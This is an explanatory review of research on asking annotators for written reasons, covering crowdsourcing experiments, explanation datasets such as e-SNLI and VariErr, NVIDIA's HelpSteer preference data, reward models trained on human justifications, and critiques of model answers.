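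Readers may gain more from arguments when they know little about the subject. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about obscure scientific and technological developments. Participants chose between two statements, read a three-round debate between two copies of an AI model, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent (p = 0.028). When a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements instead, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent.

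This is encouraging, but the debate readers started below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so even random second answers would have raised their score. After the intervention, the two groups were nine points apart. Judging from the percentages, each group seems to have had only 80 to 90 people, so a gap that size could be chance.

Together, the experiments suggest that an argument helps when it contains information readers lack, such as a forgotten rule or an unfamiliar fact. The workers in the story experiments could already see the relevant passages, so the arguments could add only interpretation, and half of the arguments favoured the wrong answer.

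### Writing a reason or reading someone else's

In a separate MicroTalk experiment on five sentences, workers answered and then reconsidered after reading an opposing argument, without having to justify their own answers. Those who read arguments by other workers reached a final accuracy of 71 percent, the same as the group that both wrote and read arguments. The match may be a coincidence, because the two groups' sentences were not all the same and everyone had written reasons in training. But the comparison provides no evidence that writing arguments improved accuracy beyond reading them.

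The same experiment showed that better-written arguments persuade more people. Workers changed their answers 20 percent of the time after reading another worker's argument, and 46 percent of the time after reading one by the researchers. Final accuracy was 80 percent with the researchers' arguments, although the nine-point advantage was not quite significant (p = 0.08). The researchers had written arguments for wrong answers too, and the share of changes that were towards the right answer was about the same whether the argument came from a researcher or a worker.

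Cicero required workers in its discussion group to give a reason with every initial answer, while those in its re-creation of MicroTalk had to give one only when nobody had yet defended their answer. If writing reasons improved first answers, the discussion group should have started ahead, but Chen and colleagues found no significant difference in initial accuracy in any of the three batches. With 9 to 16 workers per batch, they could have missed a gain of seven points. Still, this result makes MicroTalk's 66 percent weak evidence that writing reasons improves first answers.

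Reading arguments does not seem to teach workers much that lasts, either. Chen and colleagues gave workers four new sentences at the end, with no arguments to read. Accuracy was 66.7 percent for workers who had not argued, 69.3 percent for those who had read stored arguments and 73.9 percent for those who had discussed. The differences were not significant, though their order is what one would expect if people learn from each other.

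The first web-page experiment, which let anyone take part, remains the best evidence that asking for a reason can help by itself. MicroTalk and Cicero admitted only experienced workers who could answer practice questions, so there was less guessing for the requirement to discourage. Learning from other workers is a separate benefit, which also appeared when reviewers used excerpts to correct labels on web pages.

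None of these experiments asked workers to write a reason and then let them change their answer without seeing anyone else's view. Such a test would show whether people catch their own mistakes by explaining themselves. The closest test is Schaekermann and colleagues' group of 24, who highlighted evidence, went on to other sentences and later reconsidered their answers alone. Their answers did not measurably improve, but highlighting a phrase is easier than explaining why a rule applies to it.

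## Compulsory explanations in question writing and language inference

Crowd workers also write the questions that researchers use to test language models. In a randomised trial published in 2021, researchers compared four ways of organising this work. Workers read a passage and wrote two multiple-choice questions about it. One group did only that, and another also had to justify their questions in writing. The remaining two groups went through rounds of training, feedback and selection. Experts judged the work in one of these groups, and fellow crowd workers judged it in the second.

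Unlike a labeller, the writer of a question also decides which answer is right, so a justification can at most improve the question. The researchers therefore measured how hard the questions were for language models rather than how accurate the workers were.

### Justifying a question did not make it harder

The table gives three of the measurements. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha among people who answered the questions. The next column shows results for a model that saw the passage and the answer options but not the question, so a high figure means the right answer was easy to guess without it.

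| Group | Agreement | Model accuracy, question hidden | Words per answer option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions only | 0.81 | 69.9% | 3.7 |
| Questions and justifications | 0.77 | 57.9% | 4.1 |
| Feedback from crowd workers | 0.71 | 57.7% | 6.9 |
| Feedback from experts | 0.67 | 52.0% | 9.1 |

Where people agreed unanimously on the answer, models did at least as well on questions written with justifications as on those written without. Expert feedback worked much better, roughly doubling the gap between human and model accuracy on the same kind of question.

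The drop from 70 to 58 percent in the hidden-question test is the best sign that requiring justifications had an effect. Workers who had to write them may have produced wrong options that fitted the passage better. The researchers do not emphasize this drop, and a similar test that hid the passage instead showed little difference (42 and 38 percent). The justification group also showed a faint sign of fatigue, as models scored 2.7 points higher on its second question about a passage than on its first, while the plain group's questions stayed equally hard.

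The researchers read 100 of the justifications and found that 48 were copies or near-copies of others. Almost all of these were uninformative, for example "Good and deep knowledge is needed to answer this question". The rest were generally much better. One writer explained that the passage used the phrase "zero-sum" while the correct answer put the same idea in other words.

The researchers conclude that asking for justifications does not work by itself, at least when nobody rewards good ones. They leave open whether removing workers who write empty justifications would help. Grading justifications could be expensive, though. In the feedback groups, experts who rated the workers' questions agreed with each other fairly well (an alpha of 0.65), but crowd workers who rated them did not (0.33).

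### Empty explanations that pass the checks

A requester can try to block empty text automatically. The largest attempt was in language inference, where annotators read a premise and a hypothesis and decide how the two are related. They choose "entailment" if the premise makes the hypothesis true, "contradiction" if it makes the hypothesis false, and "neutral" if it does neither. For example, a premise in which an adult is holding a stick contradicts the hypothesis that the adult is walking away empty-handed.

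In *e-SNLI* (2018), Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues had Mechanical Turk workers explain the labels of about 570,000 such pairs. The workers saw the correct label before writing their explanations. For the pair above, one wrote that holding a stick means using one's hands.

The workers first had to highlight the words that mattered, including at least one in each sentence for a contradiction. Their explanation then had to reuse at least half of the highlighted words and add others, because Camburu and colleagues wanted workers to link the keywords, not just list them. The program also rejected explanations of fewer than three words and copies of either sentence.

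Workers found sentences that met all these conditions without explaining anything. A common one for neutral pairs was "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]", with both sentences pasted in whole. That statement is true of every neutral pair, so it only repeats the label. In one pair, the premise described a woman standing behind a laughing child on a swing, and the hypothesis called them a mother and daughter. A useful explanation would point out that the woman need not be the child's mother.

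Camburu and colleagues listed dozens of these formulas, searched for explanations that nearly matched one, and had workers replace them, which affected 11 percent of the dataset. By their final count, 9.6 percent of explanations were still wrong or uninformative, and the rate for entailment was almost 20 percent. The rates for the three labels average about 12 percent, so the overall figure looks slightly low for a dataset with equal numbers of each. Some copying also remained. *NILE* (2020), which later trained models on the dataset, still had to drop explanations containing the entire premise or hypothesis.

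Lazy workers were only part of the cause. In many entailment pairs, the hypothesis is little more than a shortened premise. If the premise is that two brown dogs are running on grass, there is little to say about why it follows that dogs are running. Camburu and colleagues also graded entailment more strictly. They required a reason for every part of the hypothesis that was not in the premise, whereas one good reason was enough for the other labels.

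The wording of the explanations largely followed the label that workers had seen. A program given the explanation but not the sentence pair identified the label 97 percent of the time. People phrase their reasons to fit the answer they are defending, even though a statement like "a woman is a person" could support either entailment or contradiction, depending on the pair. When Camburu and colleagues trained a model to produce explanations, it labelled 84 percent of new pairs correctly, the same as a model trained on labels alone.

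CoS-E, the dataset of explanations for answers to commonsense questions, had similar checks. In *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) required workers to highlight at least one word in the question and write at least four words of their own. The program rejected text copied from the question or the options. Afterwards, the researchers deleted formulaic explanations saying that the answer was the only correct or obvious option, and collected new ones.

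The recurring filler sentence in CoS-E, "Rivers flow trough valleys", has exactly four words. It copies nothing from most questions and matches none of the formulas. A simple count of repeated sentences would have caught it, but each check applied to only one explanation at a time. Each question also had only one annotator, so there was no second explanation to compare with the first.

Most of the other explanations were not much more informative. *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* found in a hand count that 88 percent of 1,221 CoS-E explanations added no background knowledge. About half of these gave away the answer without explaining it, and the other half neither gave away the answer nor explained it. One worker who had to explain why someone would like a large house wrote "This word is most relevant".

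A later dataset for the same questions, ECQA, asked annotators to explain why the right option is right and why each of the other four is wrong, which a stock sentence cannot do. In a comparison of 120 questions, raters thought that the ECQA explanation added useful knowledge for 86 percent and the CoS-E explanation for 30 percent. ECQA also collected its explanations more carefully in general, so the more specific request may not account for the whole difference.

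Poor explanations can also look useful in a test. Rajani and colleagues report that a model's accuracy rose only from 63.8 to 65.5 percent when it had human explanations during training, but to 89.8 percent when it also had them for the questions it was answering. They call this second comparison unfair. The workers knew the right answer when they wrote the explanations, and 58 percent of the explanations contain it.

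### Using explanations to judge labels

The workers for e-SNLI and CoS-E explained labels they had not chosen. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had annotators choose their own labels, explain them, and later judge whether the explanations were valid, in order to separate mistakes from legitimate disagreement. When two annotators give different labels, the labels alone don't show whether one of them misread the sentence or the sentence has two readings.

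The researchers selected 500 language-inference pairs from a collection in which people were known to disagree. The four annotators were master's students in computational linguistics and one of the authors. In the first round, they could give a pair more than one label, with a one-sentence explanation for each. At least a month later, they saw all the labels and explanations for each pair, including their own, without names, and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label.

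One premise was that the price of newspaper preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece". The hypothesis was that preprints can cost as much as $5. The four annotators gave three different labels.

| First-round label | Explanation, shortened | Writer's later verdict | Others who accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Five dollars for a piece of newspaper | Rejected | 0 of 3 |
| Neutral | The text says how low the price may be, not how high | Accepted | 3 of 3 |
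| Neutral | The text does not give a maximum price | Accepted | 3 of 3 |
| Contradiction | The text says 5 or 6 cents, not $5 | Rejected | 2 of 3 |

Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if none of the annotators who gave it still stand by their explanations afterwards. Entailment and contradiction are therefore errors here, and only "neutral" remains. If a majority of the other annotators had decided instead, "contradiction" would also have been kept. The annotator who gave that label had presumably noticed, after reading the other explanations, that you can't infer the highest price from the lowest.

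On another pair, about Jesuits in Asia, one annotator justified the label "entailment" by writing that "the speaker does not understand". Neither sentence mentions a speaker, so the explanation almost certainly belonged to a different pair. The web-page study treated similar mismatches, in which workers pasted excerpts from the wrong page, as spam, but this one was probably a careful annotator's mistake. Without the explanation, the label would have looked like a real disagreement about the pair.

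The annotators wrote 1,933 explanations and later rejected 221 of their own (11 percent). Counting each label once per pair gives 878 labels, of which 129 (15 percent) turned out to be errors. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.35 to 0.50 when the researchers removed the explanations their own writers had rejected. It rose to 0.69 when they kept only what the other annotators accepted, but that result is partly circular, because the annotators were removing labels they disagreed with. More than one label survived on many pairs, so the procedure did not simply force everyone to agree.

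The annotators saw everyone's explanations before judging their own, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have found the same mistakes alone. They also judged each label together with its explanation, so an annotator who chose the right label but explained it badly might reject the pair. The label would then count as an error unless another annotator had explained it better.

The procedure took each annotator about 26 hours in the first round and 15 in the second, which adds up to 20 minutes of work per sentence pair. The second round alone took almost half an hour for every error found.

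Some of those errors could have been found with less work. Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested several ways of ranking the 878 labels from most to least suspicious. Ranking them by how often the other annotators had accepted the explanations put 47 errors in the top 100. Ranking them by how few of the four annotators had chosen each label, which requires no explanations or second round, found 42. A random ranking would have found about 15. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 found 46 after reading the explanations, so a requester who already has written reasons might not need people to judge them.

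### Whether a rejected label is really an error

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the VariErr data in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* and found that annotators differed widely in how often they rejected their own explanations, while the sentence pair made almost no difference. They estimate that a typical annotator rejects about 7 percent of their own explanations, a fairly strict one 21 percent and a fairly lenient one 2 percent. These figures are rough because there were only four annotators.

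Chew and colleagues take this as evidence that annotators have their own stable interpretations of the task, but differences in strictness seem a simpler reason. In the same analysis, some judges accepted far more explanations than others did. Who had written an explanation hardly mattered, so no annotator was writing much worse ones than the rest. An "error" in this dataset may therefore partly reflect how self-critical the writer was.

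The results for ambiguous pairs also support the original idea that a second look can distinguish disagreement from error. Annotators were much more likely to depart from the consensus on these pairs but somewhat less likely to reject their own explanations, as one would expect if both readings were defensible. However, Chew and colleagues identified the ambiguous pairs from the annotations themselves, so the higher rate of departures from the consensus is partly a result of how the pairs were chosen.

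Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025), in *EVADE*, replaced the annotators with language models, which wrote explanations and then scored them. People had written explanations for an average of 1.76 of the three possible labels for each pair, but three of the four models wrote explanations for all three every time. A model's explanation for a label was therefore no evidence that the label was right, and the method had to rely on the scoring step to identify the right labels.

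Zuo and colleagues also trained small models on the VariErr labels and tested how well they predicted the votes of 100 crowd workers on other sentence pairs. Removing the labels that annotators had rejected made the predictions worse, raising the mismatch from 0.17 to 0.25, where 0 is a perfect match. Removing the labels that language models had rejected usually hurt them less, but in 23 of 24 comparisons the predictions were still worse than with all the labels kept. In all 24, the models' F1 scores for predicting the labels themselves improved.

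This does not prove that the annotators had rejected good labels. The 100 crowd workers made mistakes too, and a model that learns to reproduce their votes has to learn some of those mistakes. Removing labels also leaves more training pairs with a single answer, which teaches the model to expect less disagreement than there is.

A recent competition on predicting disagreement used the explanations in another way. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) asked teams to predict either how annotators as a group would split or what each one would answer. The competition used the first-round VariErr labels, so teams also had to predict labels that the annotators later rejected. For a new dataset, the same four people rated whether 500 pairs of questions meant the same thing and explained each rating.

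The three best systems at predicting individual answers on these two datasets all used the explanations. The winner, described in *twinhter at LeWiDi-2025*, had an error rate of 0.12 on VariErr, compared with 0.35 for always guessing the most frequent answer. Leonardelli and colleagues conclude that explanations consistently helped. That is plausible, since past explanations can show which annotators read sentences literally and which assume more. But if a system is also given the explanation for the answer it has to predict, it may only be recognising the label from the wording, as the program trained on e-SNLI could.

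Predicting how the annotators would split did not require human explanations. Staliūnaitė and Vlachos (2025), in *Uncertain (Mis)Takes at LeWiDi-2025*, had a language model write 128 explanations for each VariErr pair and measured how much their meanings differed, reasoning that an ambiguous sentence produces explanations that don't support each other. Their system tied for first on that task.

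## Written reasons in language-model preference datasets

An annotator who labels a pair of sentences can justify the label by citing its definition. In a preference comparison, however, one answer may be more accurate and the other easier to read, and the choice alone doesn't show which of these mattered more. Some developers therefore ask annotators to write a reason for every choice.

NVIDIA has released two large datasets of this kind. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, describe what they believe was the first open, general-purpose preference dataset with justifications written by people. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, describe a successor more than four times as large. In both projects, everyone who compared answers had to justify their choice.

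### What the annotators had to write

Annotators saw a user's prompt, often with the earlier conversation, and two answers from language models. They first rated each answer on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Then they said whether one answer was slightly better, better or much better than the other, which gave a score from −3 (the first much better) to 3 (the second much better). They could not declare a tie, because the researchers wanted them to look closely at small differences. They could reject both answers only if the two were too bad to compare.

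Three to five annotators judged each pair independently. In 2024 they had little guidance on how to write their justifications, which averaged four sentences, or about 480 characters. NVIDIA kept 24,698 justifications after dropping those that never stated which answer was better. In some of the dropped ones, the annotator called the two answers equally good, which the scale did not allow.

The 2025 rules were much stricter. A justification had to be 10 to 50 words long and open with a sentence in a fixed form, stating which answer was better and by how much. The rules banned links, lists, vague statements and phrases like "I think that". Annotators could search the web but not use chatbots. The average length of a justification fell to 215 characters.

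The 2025 dataset has 40,476 comparisons, about half of them on specialist tasks in science, programming or languages other than English. More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions took part. Those who judged science answers needed a relevant degree, and those who judged code needed work experience as software engineers.

The fixed opening sentence makes the text easy for a program to read, but annotators have to write the verdict before the argument. By then they have also rated both answers, and the 2025 guidelines tie the strength of the preference to the gap between the two helpfulness ratings. An annotator who notices while writing that the reason is weak may have to change several earlier entries, so this order is a poor one if the writing is meant to improve the choice.

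### One comparison and its reason

In one example from the 2024 guidelines, a user asks for four actions that can increase the emission of oxygen, marked with lower-case letters starting from D. The first answer suggests planting trees, growing algae, creating green spaces and keeping indoor plants, and marks them d to g. The second uses capital letters and recommends exercise, claiming that faster respiration releases more oxygen, although respiration consumes it.

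The annotator labeled the first answer "much better" and noted in the justification that the second answer's markers are not lower case and that it "has incorrect facts about respiration". A developer could not tell from the label alone whether the annotator had noticed the scientific error or only the capital letters. A model trained on many such labels might learn to respond to either.

The other examples are less informative. In one, the first of two correct explanations of photosynthesis is rated "slightly better" because its style and formatting are preferable and it gives additional facts. The justification omits which facts these are and what is better about the formatting. Annotators who copied this example would have written justifications that could apply to thousands of other comparisons.

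Wang and colleagues had a language model classify what the 2024 justifications discussed. Helpfulness came up in 77.5 percent of them, correctness in 61.4 percent and verbosity in 23.6 percent. Only 5.9 percent mentioned stylistic qualities such as friendliness or humour. The researchers take this as a sign that their instruction to focus on substance worked. But the instruction may have changed only what annotators wrote, since annotators who know that style should not matter have a reason to leave it out of their explanations even if it affected their judgments.

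### Agreement before and after filtering

Agreement on the raw 2024 preferences was only moderate, with a weighted kappa of 0.489, even though every annotator had to write a justification. This version of kappa penalizes a disagreement between −3 and 3 much more than one between −1 and 1.

Kappa rose to 0.843 after filtering. For each pair of answers, the researchers kept the three scores closest to each other and dropped the pair if those three were more than two points apart. If four annotators gave −3, −1, 2 and 3, the closest three would be −1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so the researchers would drop the pair. Also dropping pairs whose average score rounded to zero raised kappa to 0.878 and left 7,118 pairs.

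The filter necessarily raises agreement, because it removes the scores of people who disagree. It also ignores their written reasons. Suppose the scores are −3, 1, 2 and 2. The filter discards the −3, even if that annotator alone checked a claim in the second answer and wrote that it was made up. The language-inference annotators who reread each other's explanations could catch a mistake like this, but a filter based only on scores can't. Filtering still helped on average. A reward model trained on the filtered data scored 93.7 on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models prefer the better of two answers, compared with 92.3 for one trained on the unfiltered data.

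*HelpSteer3-Preference* reports a kappa of 0.890 for the 2025 dataset after similar filtering. The justifications were less than half as long as those in the 2024 dataset, so high agreement evidently did not require longer ones. But the annotators, prompts and models had also changed.

### Learning from scores or from written reasons

The usual kind of reward model never sees the justifications. It reads one answer at a time and gives it a score, and training adjusts the scores until the answers that people chose come out ahead. For each pair, the training program tries to reduce this quantity:

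loss = −log σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

r₁ is the score of the chosen answer and r₂ the score of the rejected one. The function σ turns the difference between them into the probability that the chosen answer is preferred. If the chosen answer scores one point higher, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31; if it scores one point lower, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. The best version in 2024 multiplied the loss by the strength of the preference, so the same mistake on a "much better" pair produced three times the loss.

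The alternative is to train a language model to imitate the annotators' text. The model reads both answers, writes a justification and ends with a sentence naming the winner. Wang and colleagues trained both kinds of model from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and tested them on RewardBench. The table gives the overall score and the scores in two of the four categories. "Hard chat" tests whether a model can pick the better of two good answers to general questions, and "reasoning" covers mathematics and programming.

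| What the model learned to produce | Overall | Hard chat | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A score for each answer | 92.7 | 83.5 | 96.0 |
| Only the name of the better answer | 90.0 | 80.0 | 90.9 |
| The sentence stating the preference | 88.4 | 78.7 | 85.3 |
| The full justification, then the verdict | 88.1 | 82.2 | 84.9 |
| Nothing (base model without this training) | 84.0 | 70.2 | 86.0 |

The model performed worse when it learned to write the justification than when it learned only the choice. The researchers suggest that a model learns why one answer is better more effectively by working it out for itself than by following people's explanations.

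The category scores suggest a narrower conclusion, because most of the loss came from mathematics and programming, where the model that imitated full justifications scored slightly below the untrained one. Annotators comparing everyday answers write a few sentences about clarity and completeness, and imitating these prepares a model poorly for checking a proof or a program. On hard chat, the category closest to the training data, training on full justifications worked slightly better than training on the choice alone. The researchers also caution that they had only about 6,600 comparisons, with loosely structured text.

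In 2025 the result appeared to reverse. The best models that wrote an analysis before scoring reached 84.2 percent on RM-Bench and 75.1 percent on JudgeBench, two harder tests of the same ability, compared with 82.4 and 73.7 percent for the best models that only gave scores. Wang and colleagues conclude that having a model write a critique before scoring helps.

However, these models did not learn from the annotators' justifications. Each model wrote its own analysis before giving its ratings, and training rewarded it only for matching the annotators' numbers, even if the analysis was absurd. If the annotators rated the two answers 4 and 2 for helpfulness and the model predicted 4 and 3, it lost one point. It lost another point for each step by which its predicted preference strength differed from theirs.

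The two kinds of model also started from different base models, and the analysis-writing ones were built on a model already trained to reason at length. When the researchers started from an ordinary model instead, the same method reached only 72.5 percent on RM-Bench and 53.4 percent on JudgeBench, where guessing gives 50. So the 2025 result shows that a model with good reasoning skills judges well when it has room to reason, but it gives no evidence that human justifications are useful for training.

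### Whether justifying improved the choices

Developers often assume that requiring written reasons improved their annotators' judgments. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* that having to give reasons encourages annotators to evaluate more carefully and leads to more reliable outcomes, citing earlier work on reward-model data that includes NVIDIA's 2025 dataset. But NVIDIA attributes the dataset's high agreement to strict recruitment, quality control and filtering.

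None of these preference projects randomly assigned some annotators to justify their choices and others not to. Without such a comparison, a better reward model is weak evidence that justifying helped. Models trained on the 2025 NVIDIA data beat those trained on the 2024 data by about five points on both tests. But the new dataset was larger, covered more kinds of task and used specialists, and any of these could explain the gain. The justifications had also become shorter, which makes them a less likely explanation.

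A reward model trained on the written reasons can improve even if writing them changed no annotator's choice, because the reasons contain information that the choices leave out. Its improvement therefore doesn't show that requiring reasons led to better choices.

The missing experiment would not be expensive for a project of this size. Suppose annotators are shown pairs in which one answer was deliberately made worse, and they pick the better answer 80 percent of the time without writing a justification and 83 percent of the time when they write one. Detecting that difference would take about 2,600 judgments in each group if the judgments were independent, and somewhat more in practice because judgments by the same person are not fully independent. NVIDIA kept three judgments for each of 40,476 pairs, or about 121,000 in total, and the estimated 5,200 judgments for the test are less than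 5 percent of that.

### Asking for reasons to learn what people value

NVIDIA's guidelines ranked the criteria for annotators to use. In 2024 the ranking began with following instructions, then correctness, formatting and clarity. The annotators' written reasons therefore mostly show how they applied NVIDIA's priorities. Other projects collect reasons to learn the annotators' own priorities.

For PRISM, a 2024 dataset by Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues, 1,500 people from 75 countries talked with language models and rated the answers. They gave written feedback on each conversation as a whole, not a separate reason for each rating. OpenAI's collective alignment project (2025) asked about a thousand people to rank several answers to the same prompt and explain their rankings. In Meta's Community Alignment (2025), which removed people for poor justifications, explanations were in practice compulsory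 on 28 percent of annotations and absent from the rest. A project that chose at random which annotations required an explanation could compare the choices made with and without one, and so test the effect of the requirement with little extra work.

Written reasons matter most when annotators have different experiences. For *The Subjectivity of Respect in Police Traffic Stops*, Golazizian, Rahmati and colleagues (2026) asked Los Angeles residents to read transcripts from police body cameras and rate, from 1 to 5, how respectfully the officer and the driver spoke to each other. They also asked them to explain each rating. Some annotators had worked in law enforcement, some had been arrested or imprisoned, and the rest had neither background.

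The ratings differed significantly between the three groups, but not by age, gender or race. Without a written reason, a rating of 2 could mean that the officer sounded angry, gave no explanation for the stop or never told the driver it was over. Golazizian and colleagues compiled a list of such elements from interviews, a survey, police training materials and earlier research. A language model then marked which elements each written reason mentioned, so that the researchers could compare a model's explanation with the annotator's.

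The project had only 27 annotators, including five with a police background and two who had been arrested or imprisoned. With only two people in the second group, a reader can't distinguish the group's views from the habits of those individuals. The written reasons help only a little, by showing whether the two objected to the same things.

### Rewarding models for finding the human reasons

In 2026 several teams again tried to use human justifications to make a better reward model, an idea that had failed in 2024. They let a model write its own reasons and rewarded it for making the same points as the annotators, instead of having it imitate the annotators' text.

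Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, explain why rewarding a model only for its choice is not enough. A model that gets the right answer to a mathematics problem has probably reasoned correctly, because there are so many wrong answers. A comparison has only two results, so a model with bad reasons will still be right about half the time. In one example, a model correctly prefers one account of the French Revolution because of its structure and calls both accounts factually correct, but the human annotator had rejected the other one because it contained historical errors.

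One study estimates that even leading models give flawed reasons for 20 to 30 percent of their correct choices, and the figure was higher for some of the models tested. But the study measured flaws by how little a model's reasons resembled the annotator's, so a valid point that the annotator left out could count against the model.

In their method, a wrong choice scores zero and a right choice scores one point, plus a bonus if another language model judges that the model's main arguments sufficiently match the human ones. To test whether the judging model needed the human reasons, the researchers checked 49 critiques by hand. GPT-5 mini correctly classified 42 of them as sound or flawed when it compared them with the human reasons, but only 24 when it judged them alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, classified 45 correctly with the human reasons and 36 without them. The sample is small,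 but GPT-5 mini's gap of 18 critiques is unlikely to be due to chance.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* uses a stricter method, in which GPT-5 splits NVIDIA's 2025 justifications into checklists of separate, concrete points and leaves out generic remarks. In one comparison, a user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips, saying that playing in advance relieves stress. The checklist from the human justifications had four points: the first answer never named the product, used hashtags and broke the length limit, and the second left out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's small model o3-mini chose the second answer, as the annotators had, but praised its emojis and layout and found none of the four points. The larger o3 made the same choice and found three.

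The reward depends on which checklist points a model finds and how early it lists them. Suppose the checklist has four points, and the model's first and third reasons match two of them. At the first match, the only reason listed so far is a match (1/1), and at the second, two of the three reasons are (2/3). The score is the sum of these fractions divided by the number of points on the checklist, (1 + 0.67) / 4, or about 0.42. If the same two reasons came fourth and fifth, the score would be (1/4 + 2/5) / 4, or about 0.16. If the model makes the wrong choice, the reward is zero.

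Wang and colleagues report scores of 87.1 percent on RM-Bench and 82 percent on JudgeBench, about 3 and 7 percentage points above models rewarded only for the right choice. The share of human annotators' points that the model found rose from 25 to 37 percent. The best of the 19 existing models they tested found only about 40 percent. A second annotator would probably not find every point on the first one's checklist either, since people who agree about a film review highlight different words.

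*RightDiff* (2026) measured what happens to a model's reasons when training ignores them. The researchers rebuilt part of the 2025 NVIDIA data around reasons that annotators agreed on. They first taught a model to describe the differences between two answers, then trained it further in several ways.

| Training | Right choice | Human reasons found | Right choice for the wrong reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
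| Descriptions only | 74.5% | 68.3% | 10.8% |
| Then rewarded for the choice alone | 75.1% | 54.1% | 22.5% |
| Then rewarded for choice plus reasons | 75.8% | 71.4% | 9.8% |

Rewarding the choice alone left accuracy about the same but made the model's reasons much worse. Adding a reward for the reasons fixed this, but improved accuracy by less than one point over rewarding the choice alone. Giving a high reward only when the model got both right improved all three measures further. On this evidence, human reasons improve a model's explanations more than its choices, although the larger gains in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* suggest that the choices can benefit too.

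A reason can also be useful in training without being written down. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, had people compare short clips of a simulated car and indicate whether safety was the reason for their choice. An ordinary preference can be given a training target of 0.75 and a safety preference a target of 1. With a target of 0.75, the reward model stops widening the gap between the two clips once the preferred one is three times as likely to win, whereas with a target of 1 it keeps widening it. The safety reasons made the car drive more safely, though it sometimes performed worse on the track. People only had to answer one extra question because the researchers had decided beforehand which reason mattered.

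### Doing without human reasons

Reasons written by people are expensive, and most preference datasets have none. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* therefore trains a second model on the comparisons that have human reasons to predict the reward on those that don't. The researchers report results comparable to having human reasons for every comparison.

Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Judging the Justification* that a model's reasons should not be judged by how closely they resemble human ones. A model's reason can be valid even if no annotator thought of it, and it can resemble a human reason but rest on a false claim. This objection applies especially to the NVIDIA data, because an annotator can't fit every good reason into 50 words.

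They instead score each reason on whether its claims are true, whether it covers the important differences between the answers, and whether it supports the verdict. They multiply the three scores and take the cube root, so that one low score reduces the result more than it would in an ordinary average. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.43 instead of 0.63.

This method used the choices from the 2025 NVIDIA data but none of the written reasons. Compared with training on the choices alone, it raised a small model's accuracy from 73.5 to 76.2 percent on RM-Bench and from 48.3 to 52.0 percent on JudgeBench. The JudgeBench figures are low because a model had to be right with the answers in both orders. So at least part of the benefit of supervising reasons does not depend on people writing them. A fair test of what the human text adds would train the same model once with that text and once with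 this method. Comparing results across papers is less reliable because the base models differ.

Another approach is to have a model write reasons for choices that people have already made. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) did this in *RationalRewards* for preferences between computer-generated images. They gave a large model the user's request, both images and the human choice, and had it explain the choice. They then showed it the images and its explanation without the human choice, and kept the explanation only if the model picked the same image as the person. About 72 percent of the explanations passed this test. A smaller model learned from them to judge images without seeing the human choice.

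The smaller model was more accurate when it learned from judgments that the large model had made after being told the human choice. On one test of image generation, it was right 64.2 percent of the time, compared with 57.4 percent when the large model had not been told. On another test, for edited images, the figures were 80.1 and 62.8 percent.

The explanations may still have little to do with why people chose as they did. If someone clicked the wrong image by accident, the large model might well generate a reason to prefer it. The filter might not catch this, because it tests whether the explanation leads back to the recorded choice, and a persuasive argument for a mistaken choice would pass. Similarly, the e-SNLI workers were given labels to explain and fitted their wording to them.

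## Written critiques of model answers

An annotator's stated reason for preferring one answer may not be the real one, and other people cannot easily check. A critique is easier to check because it names a fault in the answer. If an annotator writes that a summary leaves out where the story takes place, anyone can read the summary and see whether that is true. A justification for a preference can instead consist of praise or a general impression that nobody could confirm or refute.

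A critique can also be the main product of an annotation task instead of an addition to a label. Developers use critiques to correct answers and to train models that find faults.

### Answering, criticizing and judging critiques

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes an early large project of this kind at OpenAI. The annotators, who were hourly contractors, read stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages, wrote questions about them and answered the questions. The main results come from questions that asked for a summary of one aspect of the text. A model trained on these answers wrote its own, which the annotators rated from 1 to 7 and critiqued. Later they judged whether the model's critiques were helpful.

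In one example, the narrator of a story describes a quiet king who does all the work himself, and the last line reveals that he is "Minecraft Steve". The model's answer gave the setting as a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the answer should mention that the setting is a video game, and the corrected answer did so.

Each critique had to name one specific fault, so "This answer could be better" was not acceptable. Annotators also rated how serious the fault was on a four-level scale from minor to critical. For the summaries, the project produced about 17,200 critiques, 46,800 judgments of whether a critique was helpful, and 16,100 corrections. It produced another 21,700 critiques for other questions about texts.

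Saunders and colleagues then tested whether the model's critiques helped people find flaws. Six annotators worked on each question. Two criticized a summary by the model, two an honest summary by a person, and two a deliberately misleading summary by a person. One annotator in each pair saw up to eight model critiques and could accept, edit or ignore them. The other had no help and served as the control.

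| Measure | No help | Model critiques shown |
|---|---|---|
| Model summaries in which annotators found a fault | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of model summaries | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Planted flaws found in misleading summaries | 27% | 45% |
| Valid critiques per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |

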